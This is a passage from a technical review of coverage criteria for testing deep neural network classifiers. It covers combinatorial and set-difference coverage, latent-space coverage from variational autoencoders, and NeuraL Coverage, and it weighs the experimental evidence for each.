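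The rule for choosing seeds seems to have affected the search much more than the choice of coverage criterion did. TensorFuzz, an earlier fuzzer that favours recently added images, found at least one failure from only 7.0% of the seeds on average. DeepHunter's rule, which makes an image less likely to be chosen each time the fuzzer alters it, raised the share to 64.6%. A new rule that limits how often the fuzzer can alter copies of the same original image raised it to 77.6%. A long list of failures can thus come from very few original images. A tester can get some variety by spreading the alterations over more seeds, without changing the coverage criterion, though the failures won't necessarily have more causes.

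## The reply from coverage of input features

Cody and colleagues published a direct rebuttal of Li and colleagues' objection in 2022. They described each image by a few features, such as which digit it shows and how much ink it contains, rather than by activity inside a network. They then compared the combinations of features in the training data with those in the test data. Their classifier had a higher error rate on images with combinations that the training data lacked. This is a different kind of coverage from the one Li and colleagues criticised, so the result does not show that structural coverage works.

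Cody and colleagues also had a practical reason for not examining the network's internals. Governments and other customers often buy a model without the right to inspect it, so they cannot compute structural coverage. They can still describe the data if the supplier tells them what the training data contained.

### Comparing two data sets

The method starts from a list of factors, which are properties of an input with a limited number of values. For a data set $D$, let $D^t$ be the set of $t$-way combinations that appear in it, and let $\mathcal{U}^t$ be the set of all valid $t$-way combinations. *Combinatorial coverage* is the ratio

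$$CC^t(D)=\frac{|D^t|}{|\mathcal{U}^t|}$$

DeepCT's dense coverage is the same ratio with neurons as the factors. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, illustrate it with four animals:

| Animal | Hair | Live birth | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | No | Yes | Ocean |
| Wolf | Yes | Yes | Woods |
| Otter | Yes | Yes | Ocean |
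| Owl | No | No | Woods |

Three two-valued factors have 12 two-way combinations, and 10 of them appear in the table, so $CC^2=0.83$. The two missing combinations are having hair without bearing live young and living in the ocean without bearing live young. Only a few species, such as the platypus, would fill the first gap, whereas most fish would fill the second. The score weights both gaps equally, just as structural coverage weights its cells equally.

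Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced an alternative in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*. Set difference combinatorial coverage (SDCC) is the share of combinations in one data set, $A$, that are absent from another, $B$:

$$\mathrm{SDCC}^t(A,B)=1-\frac{|A^t\cap B^t|}{|A^t|}$$

SDCC depends on the order of the two data sets. Suppose the training data are the orca, the wolf and the otter, and the test data are the owl and a bear with the same three values as the wolf. The test animals contain six pair combinations, and only the owl's three are absent from the training data, so SDCC(test, training) is 3/6, or 0.5. The training animals contain seven combinations, four of which are absent from the test data, so SDCC(training, test) is 4/7, or about 0.57.

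Neither calculation uses the universal set. A combination counts only if some input in one of the data sets produced it. This excludes impossible combinations, and adversarial ones count only if the data include adversarial examples. The drawback is that SDCC cannot detect a gap that both data sets share. For example, both sets of animals lack fish, but neither score reflects this.

SDCC also does not address part of the 2019 argument. Li and colleagues doubted that inputs in the same cell succeed or fail together, and comparing two data sets does not make them more likely to do so.

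### The experiment with rotated digits

Cody and colleagues took 10,000 MNIST images, 1,000 of each digit, and rotated copies of them anticlockwise by 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 degrees. They described every image by four factors:

- *Digit* is the correct label, from 0 to 9.
- *Circle* is true for the digits 0, 6, 8 and 9, which contain a closed loop, and false for the rest.
- *Density* sorts the images into four equal groups by average pixel value.
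- *Autoencoder region* depends on a second network. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. Cody and colleagues trained one on the upright images to compress each image into 32 numbers. They reduced these to the two directions in which the images varied most, and divided the resulting square into 25 equal regions.

These factors have at most 458 valid two-way combinations, of which 400 involve the autoencoder region. Each image contains six of these combinations. Natural inputs are not sparse in a space this small, whichever data sets the tester compares, so the coarse factors help as much as SDCC does in avoiding Li and colleagues' sparsity problem.

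Cody and colleagues trained a classifier on 9,000 upright images. They tested it on the remaining 1,000 upright images and on 10,000 images at each of the other angles. They called a rotated image covered if all six of its combinations appear in the upright data, and uncovered otherwise.

| Angle | Accuracy | SDCC(0, angle) | SDCC(angle, 0) | Accuracy, covered images | Accuracy, uncovered images | Uncovered images |
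|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| 15° | 95% | 0.04 | 0.07 | 96% | 81% | 161 |
| 30° | 75% | 0.06 | 0.05 | 76% | 51% | 375 |
| 45° | 44% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 49% | 18% | 1,683 |
| 60° | 27% | 0.15 | 0.07 | 31% | 10% | 2,126 |
| 75° | 20% | 0.25 | 0.07 | 24% | 9% | 2,547 |
| 90° | 17% | 0.28 | 0.09 | 21% | 9% | 3,152 |

(The paper's counts of covered and uncovered images at 75 degrees add up to 10,090, so one of them must be a misprint.)

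At every angle, the classifier was less accurate on uncovered images, and from 60 degrees upwards it did no better on them than guessing. But most of its errors were on covered images. At 45 degrees, covered images accounted for about 4,240 of about 5,620 errors, and at 15 degrees they accounted for more than 90%. A tester who examined only the uncovered images would find errors at a higher rate but miss most of them.

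The combinations matter more than the autoencoder regions alone. Cody and colleagues also tried a looser rule that counts an image as uncovered if its region contains any uncovered image. Under this rule, the accuracy gap at 45 degrees was smaller, with 55% for covered images and 39% for uncovered ones. At 90 degrees the gap reversed, with 14% for covered images and 18% for uncovered ones.

This is probably because the digit label is one of the factors. Suppose a rotated 7 falls in a region that contains upright 2s but no upright 7s. The training data has no 7s in that region, so the image is uncovered, and the classifier will probably misclassify it as a 2. Structural criteria cannot flag such an image, because their cells do not include the correct label. But a tester who uses the digit factor has to label an image before finding out whether it is covered.

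### Does this answer the objection?

Cody and colleagues concede that the objection may hold for DeepGauge and DeepCT, but they write that their results "clearly falsify" Li and colleagues' initial experiments, which found no correlation on natural inputs. They justify the comparison by arguing that measuring coverage over the data is equivalent to considering a network's input layer.

That equivalence does not hold. The input layer of a digit classifier contains 784 pixel values. Density is a simple function of those values, but the digit and circle factors come from the label, which the classifier never receives. The autoencoder region depends on what a separate network has learned. Cody and colleagues say they chose their factors partly to avoid meaningless combinations of pixel values.

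SDCC(0, angle), the share of upright combinations that are missing from the rotated data, rises at every step as accuracy falls, so the rank correlation is perfect. However, the comparison covers seven angles for one classifier, and the angle itself, or anything else that changes steadily as the images turn, would predict the order of the accuracies equally well.

Cody and colleagues report that the correlation disappeared in initial experiments when they left out the autoencoder factor. This is unsurprising, because rotating a digit does not change its label or the circle factor, and hardly changes its density. They added the autoencoder factor because they needed one that responds to rotation. A tester who does not know how future inputs will differ from the training data cannot choose factors that way.

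The direction of the comparison is another problem. For unfamiliar inputs, the relevant measure is SDCC(angle, 0), the share of test combinations missing from the training data. It is 0.07 at 15, 60 and 75 degrees, although accuracy falls from 95% to 27% to 20%.

The direction that does follow accuracy is harder to interpret as a warning. A test set consisting of a single upright 3 contains only six combinations, so if the training data contain 300, at least 98% of the training combinations are missing from the test set. Yet the classifier would very probably get the image right. SDCC(0, angle) can be informative only if the test sets are similar in size, as they were in this experiment.

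Most importantly, rotation is a distribution shift, meaning that the test data differ systematically from the training data. A measure might be very good at detecting that all the images have been rotated by 60 degrees but useless for ranking two sets of upright digits. Chen and colleagues' random sets of natural inputs are a more relevant test of Li and colleagues' claim, and they showed only weak correlations between structural coverage and failures.

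The rebuttal does give good evidence for the narrower claim that coverage relative to the training data can help predict errors on images that nobody has attacked, if the tester chooses suitable factors. Among images rotated by 45 degrees, accuracy differs by 31 percentage points between covered and uncovered images. Rotation alone cannot explain this difference, because the angle is the same in both groups. Part of it may come from the mix of digits, since a rotated 0 still looks much like a 0 and may be covered more often than a rotated 7, and a breakdown by digit would show whether it does.

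### Choosing training data by coverage

Cody and colleagues also compared a classifier trained on 9,000 images rotated by 15 degrees with one trained on 12,000 images divided equally between rotations of 0, 15 and 30 degrees. On 30,000 images rotated by 30, 45 and 60 degrees, the first was about 73% accurate overall and the second about 85%. The number of uncovered images fell from 1,337 with the first training set to 232 with the second.

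They take this as evidence that training sets with better coverage produce more robust classifiers, but the second classifier also had the advantage of training on a third more images and on images at 30 degrees, one of the three test angles. A control would need a training set of the same size and mix of angles, but with fewer combinations.

Cody and colleagues had less success using uncovered images to improve a classifier. They took the classifier trained on upright digits and trained it further on images rotated by 60, 75 or 90 degrees. Uncovered images alone brought no improvement, and adding 50 or 100 of them to a random sample gave a worse result than the random sample alone. Images chosen by the looser rule did help. They suggest that the uncovered images are scattered edge cases, and that fitting them distorts how the classifier handles more typical images.

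By contrast, Lanus and Freeman describe a 2021 study in which selection by SDCC worked. Ahamed and colleagues added a small number of images from a new setting to the original training data, and accuracy rose more when they selected those images by set difference than when they picked the same number at random. The two results need not conflict, because Ahamed and colleagues kept the original training data.

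### Aircraft in satellite images

The SDCC researchers most often cite a case involving two sets of satellite images from California. In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues describe a model that decides whether an image contains an aircraft. One data set had 21,151 images and the other 10,849. The model lost accuracy when it was trained on the larger set and tested on the smaller one, but not when the sets were swapped. They argue that SDCC could have predicted this counterintuitive result.

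According to 2024 slides by Lanus, Lee and Freeman, the northern images included 98% of the combinations found in the southern ones, but the southern images included only 88% of those in the northern ones. When each model was used in the other region, the southern model therefore faced a larger share of unfamiliar combinations, and it was the one that lost accuracy.

This explanation makes sense, but it rests on a single pair of data sets, and a random guess would have had a 50% chance of predicting the right direction. It also conflicts with the MNIST experiment. For the aircraft, the useful score is the share of test combinations missing from the training data, which hardly followed accuracy for the rotated digits. The opposite score did follow accuracy for the digits but is misleading for the aircraft, where it is 2% for the transfer that failed and 12% for the one that worked. A tester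 could not tell from these two studies alone which score to use.

A later experiment on aircraft images is more convincing because the researchers controlled coverage directly. As Lanus and Freeman describe it, the researchers removed one combination of metadata values from the training set, trained a new model, and tested it on images with and without that combination. They repeated this for other combinations, keeping the training set size and model architecture the same. They measured precision, the share of reported aircraft that were real, and recall, the share of real aircraft that the model found.

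The effect depended on which factor they removed. The slides give p-values for precision and recall of 0.0002 and 0.0007 for the biome (the type of natural environment), and 0.0029 and 0.0011 for the hour of day. For image resolution, both are between 0.02 and 0.03. The season had a significant effect only on recall (p = 0.038), and the camera's maximum angle from the vertical had no significant effect on either. Correcting for ten tests lowers the threshold to about 0.005, which only the biome and the hour of day meet. Missing combinations can therefore cause errors, but only some factors matter, and Lanus and Freeman warn that including unimportant factors or leaving out important ones can make coverage misleading.

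### Metric learning and the size of the groups

In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, Cody and Freeman (2023) looked for a more systematic way to obtain useful factors. Metric learning transforms the data so that examples of the same class are closer together and examples of different classes are farther apart. Cody and Freeman applied three metric learning methods to six public data sets, including measurements of wine, rice and yeast, and divided each resulting dimension into five intervals. This time, they did not include the class label as a factor.

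For each data set, they trained three kinds of classifier on ten random splits and separated the correctly classified test examples from the misclassified ones. They then computed the share of training combinations missing from each group. They took a larger difference between the groups to mean that SDCC predicts errors better. They made 18 comparisons, one for each data set and combination size (two, three or four factors). The best of the three metric-learning methods gave a larger difference than the original features in 10 comparisons, about the same in five, and a smaller one in three, all on the rice data.

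Picking the best of three methods separately in each comparison favours metric learning. The methods also learned from the labels of all the data, including the test examples. A more basic problem with the measure is that the two groups differ in size. The wine data contain 178 samples, so each test set has about 36. The decision tree was 85% accurate, which leaves about 30 correct samples and five errors. With 13 features, each sample contains 78 pair combinations, so the five errors can contain at most 390 of the possible 1,950, while the 30 correct samples can contain far more. The errors would therefore appear to miss more training combinations even if the classifier made them at random.

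Two of Cody and Freeman's findings fit this explanation. The difference between the groups grew with the classifier's accuracy, as it would if the imbalance in size caused it. The only case with almost no difference was the decision tree on the yeast data, which was 48% accurate, so its two groups were nearly equal in size. Comparing the errors with an equally large random sample of correct examples would show how much of the difference remains. Until someone does this, the study adds little to the evidence that SDCC anticipates errors.

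### Active learning

A fairer test is whether coverage helps someone make a decision. In active learning, a developer has many unlabelled examples and can afford to label only some of them. Katragadda, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage*, score each unlabelled example by the combinations it would add. If $m_t(x)$ is the number of $t$-way combinations in example $x$ that the labelled data lack, its coverage density is

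$$c(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{6}\frac{m_t(x)}{t}$$

Suppose an example has three features, and one pair of its values is new but no single value is. The triple containing that pair is then also new, so the example scores 1/2 for the pair and 1/3 for the triple, or about 0.83 in total. One of their methods labels the examples with the highest coverage density. Another multiplies this density by the model's uncertainty about the example. They chose examples using a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees), then checked whether the same labelled data also suited two other kinds of model.

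The table shows each method's median score over six data sets. The researchers measured performance throughout the labelling process and rescaled it so that the worst method on a data set scores 0 and the best scores 1.

| Method | Random forest | Decision tree | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.455 |
| Uncertainty | 0.498 | 0.129 | 0.003 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.797 | 0.622 | 0.854 |
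| Coverage density | 0.160 | 0.344 | 0.534 |
| Uncertainty × coverage density | 0.779 | 0.798 | 0.908 |

Choosing examples by coverage density alone did worse than choosing at random on two of the three models. Choosing by uncertainty alone transferred badly to the two new models, where the product of coverage density and uncertainty did best. A plausible reason is that uncertainty favors examples that confuse one particular model, while coverage spreads the choice over more of the data.

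The rescaling makes the differences look larger than they are. For the random forest on one data set, the original scores of all the methods were within 2% of each other. In the eight cases where switching to a new model clearly improved performance, the combined method always beat random choice, but by less than 1.5% in six of them. Each result is an average of only three runs. Katragadda and colleagues provide some evidence that coverage can complement a model's uncertainty when choosing training data, but they did not study whether coverage finds failures in a finished model.

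### How often a combination occurs

SDCC records only whether a combination is present, so one example counts as much as a thousand. That suits ordinary software, where a faulty combination usually fails every time. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a model learns from repetition, and that a single training example may not affect its behaviour. A presence-based score can also be similar for training sets that differ greatly in how many test images they cover. In the MNIST experiment, the share of test combinations missing from training was almost the same for both training sets (0.078 and 0.070), but the first left nearly six times as many test images uncovered.

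Counting how often value combinations occur may not give testers a simple rule either. In a pilot study with several classical machine-learning methods on one data set, Lanus and colleagues varied how unevenly the combinations occurred in the training data. Greater imbalance sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it. Standard measures of feature importance did not predict the effect, and adding more data did not necessarily remove it.

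The meaning of full coverage also depends on how the tester defines the factors, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) explains for systems that answer questions about images. Suppose a tester has five ways to alter an image and five ways to alter a question, each at three strengths. If each alteration at each strength is a separate value, there are two factors with 15 values each, and two-way coverage requires all 225 pairs. If the type and strength of each alteration are separate factors, 25 tests can cover every two-way combination, but those tests may never combine a heavily blurred image with a badly garbled question. Because both test sets would score 100%, *M$^3$-Test* judges a test set by the failures it exposes on requests the system answers correctly when nothing is altered, and not by input coverage alone.

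## Criteria that take account of the data distribution

Cody and colleagues chose most of their factors by hand. A generative model, which learns to produce new examples that resemble its training data, can supply factors automatically, and several researchers have used one to measure coverage over plausible inputs only. NeuraL Coverage (NLC), a criterion from 2023, still uses a network's internal values, but it measures how widely each layer's outputs spread instead of counting cells. Both approaches reduce the problem of empty cells, but neither ensures that inputs which count as alike will succeed or fail together.

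### Factors from a generative model

Most work on plausible inputs uses a variational autoencoder (VAE). Like the autoencoder Cody and colleagues used, it has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers (its latent code), and a decoder, which reconstructs the image from that code. The space of all codes is called the latent space. Training a VAE also pushes the codes of the training images towards a standard normal distribution in each dimension, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A tester can therefore draw a random code from that distribution and decode it into a new image.

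*Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) illustrates this with black-and-white images of simple shapes. Each image has 4,096 pixels, but the VAE describes it with six numbers. Changing one number at a time moved the shape sideways or up and down, or altered its size, rotation or outline. The sixth number had no visible effect, so a coverage criterion can ignore it. But the data set was designed to vary in exactly five ways. For ordinary photographs, nobody has a reliable way to count or name the features a VAE has learned.

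Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, proposed dividing each latent dimension into $k$ sections with equal shares of the probability and requiring a test for every combination of sections. For $k=4$ and a standard normal distribution, the boundaries are at −0.67, 0 and 0.67. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, call this manifold combination coverage. If $q(x)$ is the code of input $x$, $\rho$ finds the section of each of its $d$ numbers, and $T$ is the test set, the score is

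$$\mathrm{MCC}(T)=\frac{|\{\rho(q(x)):\ x\in T\}|}{k^d}$$

In their MNIST example, they divided each of two dimensions into ten sections, giving 100 cells. They selected 45 images, leaving out all the 2s and 6s, and these covered 34 cells. Decoding codes from the uncovered cells produced some 2s and 6s, and also a 0 in a style that the test set lacked. Testers can't see what is missing in this way with structural criteria, because a neuron's output range has no obvious meaning to them.

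The score does not depend on the network under test, so retraining the network does not change it. The score is also the same for two networks with opposite weaknesses, such as one that fails on thin digits and one that fails on slanted digits.

### Requiring combinations of a few dimensions

Counting full combinations soon makes coverage sparse again. Byun and colleagues divided each of seven dimensions into five or six sections, which gives 78,125 or 279,936 cells. A test set of 10,000 images can cover at most 12.8% or 3.6% of them, respectively.

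Input distribution coverage (IDC), the criterion that Dola, Dwyer and Soffa proposed, counts $t$-way combinations instead. It works in four steps:

1. A separate detector discards test inputs that do not resemble the training data.
2. The encoder turns each remaining input into a latent code.
3. The tester finds the section that each number in the code falls in, using sections of equal probability.
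4. The score is the number of $t$-way combinations of sections that the tests cover, divided by the number that are feasible.

The first step matters because a VAE's codes are meaningful only for inputs like its training data. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) had already used a VAE's probability estimates to check whether inputs generated by other tools are valid. *TEASMA* (2023) points out that structural criteria also count coverage from inputs outside the training distribution. A working detector would remove such inputs, including white noise.

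For MNIST, Dola and her co-authors later used nine dimensions with 20 sections each. These settings give 512 billion full combinations but only 672,000 three-way combinations, and each image covers 84 of the three-way ones. If the 10,000 MNIST test images were spread like independent draws from the normal distribution, they would cover about 71% of the three-way combinations. Natural inputs are not sparse at this level, so Li and colleagues' argument about nearly empty cells is much weaker here.

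Even with equal sections, some cells can contain more data than others. If two latent dimensions always rose and fell together, dividing each into four sections would give 16 pairs, only four of which could occur. Some kinds of VAE reduce such correlations, but they rarely make the dimensions completely independent. Byun and colleagues set their boundaries from the actual codes of the training images because a VAE never matches the normal distribution perfectly. This corrects each dimension separately but does not remove the correlations between them.

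### Generating tests from the latent space

*CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) reverses the procedure to generate tests. It first builds a list of section combinations that includes every feasible $t$-way combination at least once. For each entry, it then picks a matching code and decodes it into an image.

The tool can also restrict the search to rare inputs. In a normal distribution with many dimensions, nearly all codes lie within a certain range of distances from the centre, and the tester can ask for codes from a thin shell at the edge of that range. For example, with two dimensions of four sections each, the shell might be a thin ring about 3 from the centre. A code with both numbers between −0.67 and 0.67 lies at most 0.95 from the centre, so the four central pairs of sections are impossible within the ring, and only 12 of the 16 pairs count. This excludes only the combinations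 that the normal distribution rules out, and some of the remaining pairs may not correspond to any natural image.

In one MNIST example, about one in 10,000 codes falls in the rare region, so finding enough of them by random sampling would be slow. *CIT4DNN* reports that its tool achieved higher coverage of rare inputs than random sampling while generating about a millionth as many inputs.

The paper also compares the tool with SINVAD, an earlier test generator based on a generative model. *CIT4DNN* achieved nine times the coverage, detected 6.5 times as many faults and ran 90 times faster. For rare inputs, it achieved 107 times the coverage and detected 111 times as many faults. The higher coverage is unsurprising, since *CIT4DNN* constructs its tests to cover every feasible combination. The gains in fault detection are more informative, but they may not be due to the coverage target alone,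 because the tools differ in other ways too.

They also depend on the decoder. If a code lies between the regions for 3s and 8s, the decoder may produce a shape that is neither, and no classification of it would be an error. This risk is probably greatest for rare codes, because the decoder had few training images there. Dola, McDaniel and colleagues state that the method needs a high-quality generator, and Guo and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping generated inputs meaningful as a common problem for this kind of testing. Researchers continue to try other generators; for example, *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses a VAE with discrete codes, a design that performs well on complex data such as images, audio and video.

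### Failures in test sets chosen by latent coverage

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa report a positive correlation between IDC and the number of failing inputs in a test set. Byun and colleagues tested manifold combination coverage on realistic inputs with a fixed budget. They used three networks for each of three tasks: recognizing MNIST digits, classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, and steering a car from Udacity road images. The MNIST pool combined newly collected and corrupted digits, and the CIFAR-10 pool was similar. The road images for testing came from different circumstances than the training images.

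For each criterion, they went through the pool in random order and kept an image only if it raised coverage, up to a limit of 10,000. They then repeated the selection with the images sorted by how certain the network was about them, least certain first. The results below are for LeNet, the smallest of the three networks, and use six sections per dimension for manifold coverage.

| Selection method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Road images |
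|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.0% | 11.4% | 16.0% |
| Manifold coverage | 7.1% | 11.5% | 46.7% |
| 20-section neuron coverage | 3.8% | 7.3% | 16.6% |
| Uncertainty alone | 41.0% | 24.5% | 65.6% |
| Uncertainty and manifold coverage | 27.2% | 23.2% | 51.7% |

The percentages seem to be failures divided by the full budget of 10,000 images. That would explain the low figures for 20-section coverage, because structural criteria often stopped adding images long before that limit. The selected images may therefore have failed at a higher rate than the table shows. Byun and colleagues nevertheless found that no purely structural criterion was meaningfully better than random selection on MNIST or CIFAR-10.

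Compared with random selection, manifold coverage almost tripled the number of failures found on road images, made no difference on CIFAR-10, and did worse on MNIST. The other two networks for each task show the same pattern. Byun and colleagues attribute the result on road images to the difference between the training and test roads, which favours criteria that select novel inputs. The poor result on MNIST may be related to the corrupted digits. An encoder trained on clean digits may discard the noise or blur and place a corrupted 7 in the same cell as a clean one. If the network fails because of the corruption, the criterion then skips the images that would expose the failure.

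Sorting by uncertainty helped far more than coverage did, and on all nine networks, adding any coverage criterion to it reduced the number of failures found. Manifold coverage was better at keeping the test set representative. Its selections of road images scored about 0.8, compared with 0.64 for random selections, on a scale where 1 means the steering angles are distributed as in the training data. A tester who wants a fair estimate of performance may value a representative test set more than a long list of failures.

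These results fit the homogeneity part of the 2019 objection. A three-way cell in a nine-dimensional latent space fixes three features and leaves six free, so it can contain both easy and difficult images. An adversarial example looks like its original and will often have a similar code, in which case it adds no coverage. This prevents attacks from inflating the score, but the criterion is also too coarse to reveal them. Latent-space coverage therefore avoids much of the sparsity problem, but the rest of the objection then applies to the generative model, whose features may not be the ones that make the network fail.

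### NeuraL Coverage and its eight requirements

Yuan and colleagues presented NLC at ICSE in 2023 together with eight requirements for a coverage criterion. The first four concern the distribution of neuron outputs, and the others are mainly practical:

1. It should describe neuron outputs as continuous values.
2. It should preferably capture correlations between neurons.
3. It should analyse how the outputs of a layer are distributed.
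4. It should consider which regions of outputs are dense and which are sparse.
5. It should be able to use knowledge from the training data.
6. It should allow matrix computation, which modern hardware performs quickly.
7. It should be cheap to update when a new test arrives.
8. It should preferably have no settings for the tester to choose.

By their own assessment, NLC meets all eight and none of the 12 earlier criteria they examined does. For each layer, they compute the variance of every neuron's output over the test set and the covariance of every pair of neurons. The covariance is the average product of the two neurons' deviations from their means. It is positive if the outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. With $m_l$ neurons in layer $l$, $\varsigma_{ij}$ for the covariance of neurons $i$ and $j$, and $\varsigma_{ii}$ for the variance of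 neuron $i$,

$$\mathrm{NLC}(T)=\sum_l\frac{1}{m_l^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m_l}\sum_{j=1}^{m_l}|\varsigma_{ij}|$$

The first layer of the four-neuron network that illustrated DeepGauge shows how this works. For inputs $a$ and $b$, neuron $n_1$ outputs 0.5 and 3.5, and $n_2$ outputs 3 and 1. The variances are 2.25 and 1, and the covariance is −1.5, so the layer contributes $(2.25+1+1.5+1.5)/4$, or 1.56. Adding input $c$, which produces outputs of 5 and 3.5, raises the variances to 3.5 and 1.17 but changes the covariance to 0. The layer's contribution falls to 1.17, even though $c$ is the only input that takes $n_1$ beyond its training range.

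Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that variance can fall when a tester adds inputs, so they update NLC only when a new input increases it. NLC is fairly fast, taking 4.4 seconds for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet, compared with 2.3 seconds for neuron coverage and 431.5 seconds for top-k neuron patterns.

### Results on noisy and adversarial test sets

To evaluate NLC, Yuan and colleagues compared test sets when they could say in advance which should score higher. For diversity, they compared a standard test set with two sets made by adding a little white noise to copies of 100 of its images. One was as large as the test set and the other was ten times as large. They argued that the real test set should score highest and the smaller set of copies lowest. For film reviews, they shuffled the words of 100 texts instead of adding noise. The table shows how much each set added to the coverage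 of the training data.

| Network and data | Criterion | Test set | Copies, ten times as many | Copies, equal number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | NLC | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 100-section coverage | 8.5% | 28.4% | 27.0% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | NLC | 6,006 | 113 | 11 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 100-section coverage | 2.2% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| LSTM, film reviews | NLC | 1,280 | 133 | 11 |
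| LSTM, film reviews | 100-section coverage | 1.9% | 5.3% | 3.0% |

NLC ranked the sets in the expected order for every image and text classifier, whereas most of the other criteria gave the largest set the highest score. This is a weakness of multisection coverage, since on CIFAR-10 noisy copies of 100 photographs added about three times as much coverage as 10,000 different photographs.

For the second comparison, Yuan and colleagues made adversarial examples from the training images, so that any rise in coverage would not come from new subjects. On ResNet50 with CIFAR-10, NLC was 1.0 for the test set, 2.4 for examples made with the CW attack and 22.9 for those made with PGD. The adversarial sets seem to have been about five times as large as the test set, since the attacks succeeded on more than 98% of the 50,000 training images. But when they attacked the test images instead, NLC for PGD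 was 8.6, so set size cannot explain the whole difference.

Boundary and strong activation coverage also rose for adversarial examples. To test whether failures or just disturbed neurons caused the increase, Yuan and colleagues altered 1,000 test images with the same attacks but kept the predictions unchanged. With CW, the altered images raised strong activation coverage of the ResNet by 2.3 percentage points, while the full test set did not raise it. This increase supports Li and colleagues' suspicion that adversarial examples can make a structural criterion look useful for the wrong reason. NLC was only 0.13 for the altered images, but this is weaker evidence in its favor because the altered set had a tenth as many images as the test set. Comparing the 1,000 images before and after alteration would have separated the effect of the attack from that of set size.

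### Spread instead of cells

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, a critical review that Kim, Humbatova and colleagues presented at ICSE 2026, questions whether NLC is a coverage criterion. In its basic form, NLC is not monotonic: it can fall as tests are added. The rule that prevents this makes the result depend on the order of the tests.

The review gives an example with one neuron. Two tests that produce outputs of 10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding two more with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to $(100+100+25+25)/4=62.5$. Under the update rule, the tester would ignore the second pair and keep the score of 100. If the tests with outputs of 5 and −5 came first, the score would be 25, and adding the other pair would raise it to 62.5, so the final score for the same four tests depends on their order.

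Kim and colleagues measured the effect by shuffling standard test sets 20 times. The lowest score was 0.8% to 4.2% below the highest on three CIFAR-10 networks, and 7.5% to 10.4% below it on three ImageNet networks. Differences this large would not change the rankings in the table above, where scores differ by a factor of two or more, but they would matter to a tester comparing two similar test sets.

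The review also objects that NLC has no upper limit and so does not indicate when to stop testing. Yuan and colleagues partly anticipated this objection in the 2023 paper, where they argued that a maximum would be inappropriate because wrong predictions cannot be eliminated, and that developers should raise the score as far as they can. They also suggested that when the score stops rising, this indicates that the tests have almost fully explored the network's behaviour.

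The single neuron shows why that inference is risky. After outputs of 10 and −10, another test increases the variance only if its output is above about 12.2 or below −12.2. If every later output fell between those values, the score would stop rising after two tests, even though those tests had covered almost nothing between −10 and 10. A thousand tests with outputs spread evenly over that range have a variance of only 33. If the range were divided into ten sections, the two tests would cover 20% of them and the thousand tests would cover them all.

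NLC avoids the problem of the universal set because it has no cells that could be empty or impossible. But it therefore can't provide the list of untested conditions that makes a low coverage score useful. It also doesn't test plausibility, so outputs far from the mean raise it whether they come from a rare photograph, an attack or noise. The 2019 objection that high coverage may reflect unnatural inputs therefore still applies to NLC.

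### What the covariance sum leaves out

A covariance matrix describes the overall shape of the distribution of neuron outputs, but NLC adds up the absolute values of the matrix's entries, which discards part of that information. Kim and colleagues give two matrices for three neurons, all with a variance of 4. In the first, neurons 1 and 2 have a covariance of 1, as do neurons 2 and 3. In the second, only neurons 1 and 3 are correlated, with a covariance of 2. Each matrix adds up to 16, so NLC has the same value for both.

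Yuan and colleagues criticised earlier criteria because rotating the outputs for one digit by 90 degrees might not change the score. NLC does not fully solve this problem. Such a rotation swaps the variances of the two neurons and reverses the sign of their covariance, so a test set containing only that digit would have the same NLC. The score can change only if the set also contains other digits.

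Kim and colleagues propose replacing the sum with the determinant of the matrix, which measures the volume of the cloud. The determinant is 56 for their first example and 48 for the second. They acknowledge that it takes longer to compute and would not restore monotonicity or order independence. Another drawback is that the determinant is zero when there are no more tests than neurons, because the cloud is then flat in at least one direction. A layer of 1,000 neurons would therefore need more than 1,000 tests before the score could rise above zero.

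Adding up the layers causes a further problem, because outputs are much larger in some layers than in others. In the review's experiments, the last layer accounted for more than 89% of NLC on every network. That layer probably contains the class scores, because in the 2023 paper the ImageNet version of each classifier has 990 more neurons than the CIFAR-10 version, and ImageNet has 990 more classes. If it does, NLC mostly measures how far the class scores spread. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting each layer separately, though two test sets may then have no clear ranking.

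### Which test set ought to score higher?

The favourable results for NLC depend on the rankings that Yuan and colleagues assumed. Kim and colleagues reject the assumption that a set of adversarial examples should have higher coverage than an ordinary test set. In ordinary software testing, a single test that exposes a bug usually covers less of the program than a large set of tests that all pass. The assumption also depends on the link between coverage and failures that Li and colleagues disputed.

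The review also gives counterexamples to the other rankings. For one, the reviewers made 101 mutants by using a tool to introduce typical developer mistakes into copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier. A test set "kills" a mutant if it reveals that the mutant differs from the original. The standard test set killed 44 mutants, and images with harmless adversarial alterations killed 46, although Yuan and colleagues had ranked such images lower. The difference is only two mutants, and the reviewers appear to have altered the whole test set, whereas the altered set in the 2023 paper had only a tenth as many images as the set it was compared with. Still, the result shows that images can be useful tests even if the current network classifies them correctly.

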